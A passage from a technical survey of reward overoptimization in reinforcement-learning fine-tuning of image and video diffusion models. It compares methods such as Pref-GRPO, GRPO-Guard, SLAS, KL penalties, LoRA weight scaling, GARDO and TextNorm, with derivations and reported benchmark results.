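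Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores does more harm when some prompts have clear winners and others have nearly tied scores, because the near ties then count for as much as the clear cases. If every prompt's scores were equally close together, the division would act much like a higher learning rate.

### Replacing scores with wins

Pref-GRPO uses a judge that looks at two images and picks the better one. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats:

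$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(x_i\succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, so small score gaps are no longer amplified.

That argument is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether the best image is far better than the rest or barely distinguishable from them.

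Pref-GRPO may also help because a judge can compare two images more reliably when it sees them together than when it scores each alone. Win rates limit the influence of outliers, too. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary GRPO, but with win rates, the top image in a full ranking gets only 1.53. If the outlier scored highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward, the smaller advantage means training reinforces the exploit less.

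Wang, Li and colleagues partly separated the two changes in an experiment that kept UnifiedReward's ordinary scores but converted them into win rates. UniGenBench in the table is their own test of 600 prompts. Its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 sampled checks.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
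| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the dark style in the sample images, so changing the objective seems to help. But it added only 0.70 of the 5.84 points by which Pref-GRPO beat ordinary UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. Most of the improvement in prompt agreement therefore came from the pairwise judge.

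The HPSv2 row also shows that the usual held-out scores can rise even when a generator gets worse in other ways. PickScore and ImageReward both rose for that generator, but it did worse than the untuned one on both tests of prompt agreement, and its sample images were oversaturated.

Wang, Li and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the judge's decisions during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This is good evidence that Pref-GRPO tolerates random errors, but it doesn't show that the method resists a consistent bias toward glossy skin in the judge. Reversing decisions according to a visible feature, such as saturation, would test its resistance to consistent bias.

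Comparing images in pairs takes longer than scoring each one separately. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, which raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With groups of 16, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### When clipping works in only one direction

Part of the overoptimization may come from the probability ratios rather than the scores. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that the clipping in Flow-GRPO almost never limited updates that made high-scoring images more likely.

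Their explanation starts with the Gaussian step. Let $s$ be the spread of the noise in a step, and let $\Delta\mu$ be the old mean minus the new one. The old generator drew the noise $z$, so the log of the ratio is

$$\log\rho=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s}$$

The first term is always negative and the second is positive as often as it is negative, so the typical ratio is below 1. In one dimension, if the mean has moved by half of $s$, the median ratio is about 0.88 and only 40% of ratios are above 1. Steps from low-scoring images then reach the lower limit more easily, but steps from high-scoring images rarely reach the upper one, so the generator can keep moving towards high-scoring images unchecked.

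The measurements fit this account. In the Flow-GRPO run that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, ratios never crossed the upper limit. They often crossed the lower limit, but only at the last denoising step, where there is little noise and $s$ is small.

The researchers also say that the mean ratio falls below 1, which the formula doesn't imply. An exact probability ratio averages 1 over samples from the old generator, because a few large values balance the many small ones. One possible reason is that the training code averages the log-probability over all the values in a latent instead of adding them up. The code would then use a root of the true ratio, and the mean of that root is below 1.

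GRPO-Guard adds the missing term back and removes the dependence on $s$:

$$\log\hat\rho=s\left(\log\rho+\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot z$$

GRPO-Guard also reweights the denoising steps. In Flow-GRPO, the gradient was about 20 times as large at some steps as at others, and GRPO-Guard reduced this to about 2.5 times.

The table compares runs without a KL penalty after the same number of training steps. The gold score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untuned generator scores 1.

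| Generator and method | Training reward | Training score, without → with GRPO-Guard | Gold score, without → with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| | Text rendering | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| | PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| | Text rendering | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

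GRPO-Guard raised the gold score in all five comparisons while the training score stayed nearly the same, so it did less damage for the same reward. People who compared 100 pairs of images for GenEval and for text rendering also preferred its image quality. But it used a lower learning rate than the baseline, which may account for some of the difference.

GRPO-Guard didn't stop overoptimization on GenEval with Stable Diffusion, where the gold score still ended 11% below the untuned generator's. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty seems to limit overoptimization better on that task. With the penalty, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 at a GenEval score of 0.95, whereas with GRPO-Guard and no penalty it fell from 1.06 to 0.87. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. Engineers could also use GRPO-Guard and the penalty together.

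The sample images from Wang, Liang and colleagues also show how training on each reward goes wrong. When Flow-GRPO trained on text rendering, the lettering took up more and more of the picture until the rest of the scene collapsed. With PickScore as the reward, faces became almost identical across different starting noises and bodies became badly proportioned. DanceGRPO's images developed horizontal and vertical stripes.

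The researchers then examined what a damaged generator predicted at each denoising step. At the early steps, it predicted the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, but not their surroundings. At the last steps, it failed to refine details and left noise in the image. This suggests that the damage in GRPO can affect the whole denoising process.

### Giving large score gaps more weight

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, revisit the division by the standard deviation. Removing it leaves the difference from the group's mean, $\Delta r_i$, so a gap of 0.1 counts 100 times as much as a gap of 0.001 instead of the same.

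They consider even this too generous to small gaps, which they expect to be mostly noise. Their method, SLAS, raises the difference to a power above 1 and keeps its sign:

$$\tilde A_i=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=1$, the larger gap counts 10,000 times as much. SLAS then divides by a standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps updates to a manageable size without making each prompt count equally.

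The formula follows from allowing larger changes where the advantage is larger. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of image $y$ and $\delta(y)$ the change to it. For each image, the method maximizes

$$A(y)\,\delta(y)-\frac{\delta(y)^2}{2\eta\,\pi_0(y)\,|A(y)|^{\gamma}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall size of the update. The second term is the cost of the change, and it is lower when $|A(y)|$ is large. Setting the derivative to zero gives a change proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,|A|^{1+\gamma}$. The derivation doesn't establish that large advantages are trustworthy, because it assumes this when it sets the cost.

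Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, using a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity as the reward for both. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while SLAS raised it to 0.67. However, SLAS lowered the counting score from 0.74 to 0.64. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised GenEval from 0.42 to 0.51, and SLAS raised it to 0.53.

On long prompts, neither SLAS nor DanceGRPO matched untuned FLUX, which scored 69.22 overall on UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench. SLAS scored 68.32 and DanceGRPO 65.72. Sun and colleagues attribute this to their mostly short training prompts. These prompts were public, whereas DanceGRPO's developers had used a curated private set, so DanceGRPO may do better with its original prompts.

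SLAS amplifies the score gaps between images in a group, while Pref-GRPO ignores their size. SLAS should work better when large gaps reflect real differences, such as a missing object. Pref-GRPO should be safer when an image can score far above its group by exploiting the reward model, because SLAS would reinforce that image more than any other. Researchers could find out which case is more common by training the same generator with each method on the same scores and having people inspect the images with the largest gaps.

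### Video

A video reward has to measure changes between frames as well as the frames themselves. Liu and colleagues say developers would need to balance realism, smoothness and coherence if they applied Flow-GRPO to video.

The simplest option is to reuse an image reward and average it over the $F$ frames of a clip:

$$R=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} r(x_f,c)$$

Improving the image scorer can't stop this reward from favoring still clips. An average can't exceed its largest term, so replacing every frame with the best one never lowers $R$ and usually raises it, which makes the highest-scoring clip a still picture. If the frames of a running dog score between 0.28 and 0.32 and average 0.30, freezing the best frame raises $R$ to 0.32.

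GRPO could gradually train a video generator to produce less movement. Clips with less movement tend to have sharper frames, so the clip with the least movement in a group may score slightly higher. Because GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, even a gap of 0.001 can produce a strong update towards less movement.

A reward that averages per-frame scores doesn't penalize flicker. Shuffling the frames would make the clip unwatchable but leave the average unchanged. A judge given only a few sampled frames also can't detect a flash or a warped limb in the frames it skips.

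Developers could penalise differences between neighbouring frames. This would discourage flicker, but it would also increase the incentive to stop moving, because a frozen clip has no such differences and would avoid the penalty. A bonus for movement would counter that incentive, but the generator might earn it with a shaking camera or a drifting background while the dog stands still.

Liu and colleagues suggest using object detectors and trackers as simple rewards for physical realism and consistency over time, though they say video will need more advanced reward models. For example, a tracker can check that a dog doesn't vanish or turn into another animal. But a motionless dog is the easiest to track, so the reward would also need to check that the requested action takes place.

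GRPO also takes more computation for video, because every update needs a group of complete clips. Engineers may therefore be tempted to use smaller groups or inspect fewer samples. At a minimum, they could measure how much the subject and the background each move in clips from every checkpoint, and compare the results with those for the untuned generator. A steady fall in movement on prompts that describe action would reveal lost motion even if every frame looked better.

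## KL penalties, early stopping and weight scaling

Engineers can limit overoptimization without changing the reward model by keeping the generator close to the reference model. They can add a KL penalty during training, stop training early, or scale down the learned weights afterwards. These methods are simple and widely used, but they limit good changes as well as bad ones.

### What a KL penalty aims for

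With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the target of training is the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalized, or "tilted" towards high scores:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this to $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ and substitute it into the penalized objective for any distribution of pictures $p$:

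$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, so the objective is highest when the last divergence is zero, at $p=p^*$.

Suppose 99% of the reference model's pictures are normal and 1% are exploits. A normal picture has a proxy reward and a true value of 1. An exploit has a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of 0. Under the tilted distribution, the odds of an exploit are $(0.01/0.99)\,e^{2/\beta}$.

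| $\beta$ | Exploits (%) | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 2.94 | 0.03 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table while the true value falls almost to zero. The change is abrupt. Exploits make up half of the pictures when $\beta=2/\ln 99\approx0.44$, and nearly all of them as $\beta$ falls a little further. If exploits were 10,000 times rarer in the reference model, this halfway point would only fall to about 0.14. In practice, a very rare exploit may be safer than this suggests, because a policy-gradient run may never sample it.

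The formula doesn't contain the true value, so if the rare pictures were excellent instead of worthless, with a true value of 3, the penalty would limit them just as much.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Tuning typically changes HPSv2 scores by a few hundredths and aesthetic predictor scores by whole points, so a $\beta$ that gives a mild penalty with the aesthetic predictor can overwhelm the reward from HPSv2.

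### Computing the penalty over denoising steps

A diffusion model has no simple formula for the probability of a finished picture, because many different denoising paths can lead to it. Researchers therefore compare whole paths. If both models add the same amount of noise at each step, the KL divergence between their paths is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

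At each step, the KL penalty grows with the squared distance between the tuned model's prediction of the next image and the reference model's.

*PRDP*, which introduces a reward-tuning method called Proximal Reward Difference Prediction, includes a proof that this quantity is never smaller than the KL divergence between finished pictures. The difference measures how much the paths to the same picture have changed. The penalty can therefore be positive even if the generator's finished pictures have exactly the same distribution as before.

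Reward backpropagation methods often use a rougher version of the KL penalty. Clark and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and original models, computed only at the last denoising step. Their sampler adds no noise after the start, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and the exact formula would divide by zero. Such a penalty still discourages change, but it doesn't directly limit change in the early steps that determine the layout.

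### The starting noise

A penalty on denoising paths can fail to produce the intended tilted distribution even if training succeeds completely. That distribution would more often use the starting noises that lead to better pictures, but the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same distribution.

Suppose half the starting noises lead to a picture that scores 1, the other half lead to a picture that scores 0, and the later steps have almost no influence on which picture appears. With $\beta=1$, the target distribution produces the better picture 73% of the time. A generator whose starting noise distribution is fixed stays near 50%, because switching pictures late in the process would carry a very large penalty.

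Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, work out what the starting noise should be:

$$p^*(x_T)\ \propto\ p(x_T)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big]$$

A starting noise becomes more likely if the reference model tends to turn it into high-scoring pictures. Their method, ELEGANT, learns this distribution before it tunes the generator:

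1. Generate samples with the untuned model and train a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise.
2. Train a second sampler to produce starting noise with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from ordinary noise.
3. Tune the generator from the new starting noise by reward backpropagation, with a KL penalty on the denoising path.

A sampler could also avoid the bias by adding enough fresh noise during sampling that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. Every starting noise would then be equally good.

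Uehara and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor, but they had no measure of the pictures' true quality. Their best evidence comes from short DNA sequences, where they knew how strongly each sequence binds to a human protein. Without a KL penalty, the proxy reward reached 1.00 and the true value 0.76. A policy-gradient method with a penalty reached 0.987 and 0.84, and their own method, ELEGANT, reached 0.989 and 0.88. Both penalized methods gave up about 1% of the proxy reward and reached a much higher true value. The run without a penalty also lacked ELEGANT's learned starting noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much that noise contributed.

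### Does collapse mean that the reward is faulty?

Clark and colleagues found that their generator collapsed to near-identical pictures, which they called reward hacking and blamed on deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, that maximizing any expected reward leads to collapse.

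Their proof is short. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score that any picture can get for a prompt. An average can't exceed its largest possible value, so

$$\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx\ \le\ r_{\max}$$

The two sides are equal only if $p$ puts all its probability on pictures that score $r_{\max}$. If there is only one such picture, the best generator produces it every time. If several tie, any mixture of them is equally good, and so is producing just one of them every time.

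The argument also covers the failed attempt to prevent collapse with dropout, which only replaces the reward with its average.

This proves a loss of diversity but is not evidence about quality. If the reward measured exactly what people want from a single picture, the one picture the generator kept repeating would be excellent. Jena and colleagues can call this repetition "reward hacking" only because they use the term for a generator that produces a very small set of pictures.

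Quality can fall only if the reward scores some pictures wrongly, as Clark's group argued. Jena and colleagues' experiments show signs of such errors. Their generators tuned on PickScore and HPSv2 consistently got lower CLIP scores than the untuned models, and drew cartoon-like images even when the prompt asked for a photo. The proof can't explain either result, since one repeated picture could still match its prompt perfectly.

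The proof also doesn't fully explain collapse, because it describes an optimum that a generator with limited weights and training time may never reach. Jena and colleagues say that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter, and they include direct preference optimization among their examples. But that method is derived from the KL-penalized objective, whose optimum keeps some variety whenever $\beta$ is above zero.

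### More penalty, less aesthetic score

The experiments in *PRDP* show what happens as the penalty grows. The method starts from the tilted distribution, in which any two pictures $x^a$ and $x^b$ for the same prompt satisfy

$$\log\frac{p^*(x^a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^a)}-\log\frac{p^*(x^b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^b)}=\frac{r(x^a)-r(x^b)}{\beta}$$

The unknown constant $Z$ cancels out. PRDP trains the generator to make the left side match the right, using the probabilities of the denoising paths and a squared-error loss.

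The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal prompts, and compared PRDP with DDPO, which had no penalty. Each run used 128,000 scored images. HPSv2 and PickScore served as held-out measures of agreement with the prompt. PickScore values here are on a scale 100 times smaller than in earlier tables.

| Generator | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
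| Untuned | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, $\beta=0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, $\beta=1$ | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, $\beta=10$ | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO produced similar pictures for every animal regardless of the prompt, as did PRDP with the weakest penalty. With $\beta=10$, PRDP's aesthetic score rose about half as much as DDPO's, while its HPSv2 score stayed level and its PickScore rose slightly.

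The table shows only the end of each run. DDPO must have passed through an aesthetic score of 7.45 on its way to 9.52, and its held-out scores may have been fine at that point. If so, stopping DDPO early would have worked as well as the penalty. Checking this would require held-out scores for DDPO's earlier checkpoints.

These values of $\beta$ don't carry over to other training code either. The code in *PRDP* averages the log-probabilities over 50 denoising steps instead of adding them, so $\beta=10$ corresponds to 0.2 or less in the formula. The main runs used values of 0.00003 and below.

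### Scaling down the LoRA weights

After LoRA training, an engineer can multiply the added weights by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the reference model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fully tuned one. As $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 1, the pictures change smoothly from one style to the other. Trying a new $\alpha$ takes no further training, so users could set the strength themselves.

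Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty, varying the strength of each method. LoRA scaling gave the best transfer from HPSv2 to PickScore. They published the comparison as a plot of the two scores, without human ratings. Their KL penalty acted only on the last denoising step, so the result doesn't show that LoRA scaling would beat a penalty applied at every step. The test is also weaker because the two scorers are closely related.

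Jena and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the comparison of LoRA scaling and the KL penalty with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. They plotted the training reward against measures of how well the tuned generator covered the untuned one's range of pictures. LoRA scaling tended to do better for models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better for models trained on HPSv2, the reward on which LoRA scaling had done better in Clark's comparison. The two groups measured different things, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general ranking of the methods.

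The KL penalty was much harder to tune. Jena and colleagues tried eight strengths for each combination of generator and reward, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. SDXL produced its best images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. In theory, a strong penalty should return the reference model, so the breakdown seems to come from unstable training.

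They also offer a theoretical reason why LoRA scaling might work. Near the point where training has minimized its loss, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl with curvature $H$. Adding a penalty $a\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{1+a}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

so halving the LoRA weights is the same as training with $a=1$. But this treats the loss as one bowl all the way back to the reference model, which is doubtful after a long run that has changed the pictures drastically. The scaling also shrinks every learned change by the same factor. It gives no reason to expect useful changes to survive better than harmful ones.

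Jena and colleagues prefer to vary the strength during sampling. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the predictions of the two models at each step:

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, so the reference model determines the layout and the tuned model finishes the picture. This schedule gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, though the margin was smaller for HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people found its images more varied and of higher quality than those from unregularized DRaFT. The participants didn't compare it with LoRA scaling.

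The method relies on a high-scoring image existing close to the one the reference model has begun to generate. This is reasonable for changes of style. But if the reference model has already laid out three dogs instead of the four in the prompt, the tuned model may take over too late to add another. Consistent with this, the researchers found little improvement in how well images matched the prompt.

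### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping is the easiest of these methods to implement, since an engineer only needs to save checkpoints and choose one. The choice is difficult because the proxy reward keeps rising even as quality declines, and a held-out score helps only if it falls when quality does.

An extension of the earlier example shows how far off a held-out score can be. Suppose the reference model makes ordinary pictures 94% of the time, better ones 5% and exploits 1%. The three kinds have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and true values of 1, 2 and 0. A held-out scorer gives the first two kinds their true values but gives exploits 1.5, halfway between their true value and their proxy reward. Suppose also that training moves the generator gradually through the tilted distributions, from large $\beta$ to small.

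As $\beta$ falls, better pictures at first become more common and the true value rises, peaking at 1.06 near $\beta=1.24$. The held-out score keeps rising until $\beta$ is about 0.27, when 85% of the pictures are exploits and the true value has dropped to 0.25. Stopping at the held-out peak would therefore select a generator that mostly produces exploits, even though the scorer correctly ranked exploits below the better pictures.

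Human ratings of a few checkpoints are a safer guide, and a small number of ratings is enough if the damage is obvious. A single checkpoint may still not suit every prompt, because training can make portraits worse while it is still improving landscapes. A single LoRA scale has the same limitation.

### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

A fixed penalty also slows learning, since it pulls the generator back towards a model that couldn't do the task well. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to keep the protection against overoptimization without slowing learning. Their method makes three changes to group-relative reinforcement learning.

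The first is a gate on the KL penalty. For each picture, let $w$ be the share of the other pictures in the batch that it beats on a given score. The picture's uncertainty is its win rate on the training reward minus its average win rate on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

$$U(x)=w_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aes}}(x)+w_{\text{IR}}(x)\big)$$

A picture that beats 90% of the batch on text rendering, but only 20% on beauty and 30% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.65. Only the pictures with the highest uncertainty receive the penalty. The share of pictures penalized starts at 10%, and rises or falls by a tenth when the average uncertainty leaves its recent range.

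GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates. This lets training continue, but it weakens the long-term protection. If training with an ordinary penalty reached its optimum before every reset, the tilts would multiply:

$$p_n(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}$$

If each round trains to the optimum and then resets the reference model, $n$ rounds give the same result as using $\beta/n$ from the start. In the first worked example, four rounds at $\beta=1$ would raise the share of exploits from 1% to 97%. In practice, resets happen well before the optimum, but over a long run the gate still has to provide most of the protection.

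The remaining change is a diversity bonus. DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, turns each picture in a group into a vector. GARDO multiplies every positive advantage by the cosine distance to the picture's nearest neighbour in the group. It leaves negative advantages alone, so bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual. These distances are normally well below 1, so the bonus in practice shrinks positive advantages, and shrinks those of near-duplicates most. An advantage of 1.4 becomes 0.42 at a distance of 0.3, but only 0.07 at a distance of 0.05.

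He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The run with an ordinary KL penalty also left out the division by the standard deviation, and they found that leaving it out slightly reduces reward hacking.

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
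| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and did much less damage. Its diversity bonus made the images more varied and also raised PickScore and HPSv3. Both scores still ended slightly below the untuned generator's, while the ordinary penalty kept them above that level. The ordinary penalty was slower, but Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run reached 0.95 with a tuned penalty and little loss of quality.

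A counting test gives better evidence that a fixed penalty can block new abilities. After training on one to nine objects, the generator had to draw ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with a strong penalty, 28% for one trained with no penalty, and 38% for GARDO.

GARDO doesn't fully prevent overoptimization in longer runs. When He and colleagues trained on text rendering, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the text score from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17, but diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57 despite the bonus.

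Some of the reported measures are also used in the method. He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen tests, although the gate uses both, and they measure diversity with the same DINOv3 features that the bonus rewards. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer checks. The gate can flag a picture only when the other scorers rank it lower than the training reward does, so it would miss a warped hand that no scorer penalizes.

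## Combining and recalibrating rewards

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not correct them. Developers can also try to reduce the errors by combining several scorers or by lowering a score when it looks unreliable.

### What combining scorers can fix

As in cross-reward evaluation, scorers of the same quality $q$ have a shared error $s$ and separate errors $a_i$. The average of $k$ such scorers is

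$$\bar r=q+s+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i$$

Averaging four scorers halves the typical size of their separate errors if those errors are independent and equally large, but it doesn't reduce any error the scorers share. For example, a texture that inflates only one of the four scores raises the average by a quarter of that amount.

Adding scorers for different qualities can penalize damage that a single scorer misses. An aesthetic predictor can't correct a detector's mistakes, but adding it to the reward lowers the total for an image with an ugly background. This helps only with damage that lowers at least one of the scores. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS and Grounding DINO together, objects still came out warped. ArtifactReward helped because it measured a fault that the other two mostly missed.

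Developers can also lower a score when it appears uncertain. GARDO, for example, uses disagreement between scorers as a sign of uncertainty to decide which pictures to penalize. This method can miss errors that all the scorers share, because shared errors don't cause disagreement.

### TextNorm

Kim and colleagues' method, TextNorm, looks for uncertainty within a single scorer. If a picture scores almost as high for "three dogs" as for "two dogs", its score for "two dogs" says little about the number of dogs. TextNorm therefore compares the picture's score for its own prompt $c$ with its scores for $m$ similarly worded prompts $c_j$ that mean something else:

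$$\tilde r(x,c)=\frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a gap between scores has to be to matter.

With $\tau=0.01$, TextNorm can reverse the ranking of two pictures made for "two dogs". The first scores 0.225 for its prompt, 0.224 for "three dogs" and 0.210 for "three cats", so its normalized score is $1/(1+e^{-0.1}+e^{-1.5})\approx0.47$. The second scores slightly lower for its prompt, at 0.220, but only 0.200 and 0.195 for the other two, so its normalized score is higher, at $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-2.5})\approx0.82$.

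For counting prompts, the alternatives can come from simply changing the number. For more complex prompts, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write them, guided by examples of common generator mistakes. The choice of alternatives matters a lot. With PickScore as the scorer, the average AUROC on TIA2 was 0.764 without TextNorm, 0.780 with GPT-4's alternatives, and 0.641 with random ones.

TextNorm's formula depends only on the differences between a picture's scores for different prompts. If strong colour adds 0.01 to a picture's score for every prompt, the addition cancels out. TextNorm should therefore remove much of the incentive for a stock look, but it also removes any general reward for a well-made picture.

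### A penalty for disagreement

Kim and colleagues also combined normalized scores from ImageReward and PickScore. For two-object prompts they took the plain average $\bar r$ of the $k$ normalized scores $\tilde r_i$. For the other prompts they subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$\tilde r_\lambda=\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\tilde r_i-\bar r)^2$$

With $\lambda=1$, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give $0.5-0.16=0.34$, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.5.

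The penalty reduces the gain from fooling one scorer but doesn't eliminate it. If a generator fools one scorer into raising its score from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.5, the combined score still rises from 0.5 to 0.66. With two scorers and $\lambda=1$, raising one score can never lower the combined score.

Combining the scorers raised the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.822, a larger gain than TextNorm alone gave. The cause of this gain is unclear because the ablation has no version that combines the two scorers without TextNorm or isolates the variance penalty. Kim and colleagues also tuned the temperature and the penalty on TIA2 itself, which probably inflates the result slightly.

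Normalization can also hurt. On the prompt for one automobile, ImageReward and PickScore separated good pictures from bad ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 1. The combined TextNorm score had an AUROC of 0.08, which nearly reverses the correct order. A figure this extreme may be based on only a few bad pictures.

### How people rated the results

Kim and colleagues tested TextNorm under three kinds of optimization, all with Stable Diffusion 2.1:

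- **Best-of-n selection.** They kept the four highest-scoring pictures from pools of up to 256 per prompt. Against ImageReward and PickScore, TextNorm's choices had two to three times as many wins as losses on prompt agreement, with similar or slightly lower image quality.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They generated 100 pictures per prompt and trained on the best 10, weighted by score. TextNorm won about twice as often as the other rewards on prompt agreement, and image quality was similar or slightly better.
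- **Reinforcement learning.** They trained with DDPO. The gain in prompt agreement was larger still, but image quality fell.

The labels' focus on prompt agreement may explain the drop in quality. The formula may also contribute, because damage that lowers a picture's scores for all prompts equally cancels out and is not penalized.

Kim and colleagues took the 30 prompts for the two fine-tuning tests from TIA2. They also used each reward to select the checkpoint for its own run, so TextNorm may have won partly because its training stopped at a better time.

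### Weighted sums

Most systems with several rewards simply add them:

$$R(x,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x,c)$$

T2I-R1 adds the scores from its preference model, detector and other scorers into one reward, and group-relative training then compares pictures by this total. A high score on one term can therefore make up for a low score on another. For example, a garish picture with all the right objects can score higher than a natural one with an object missing.

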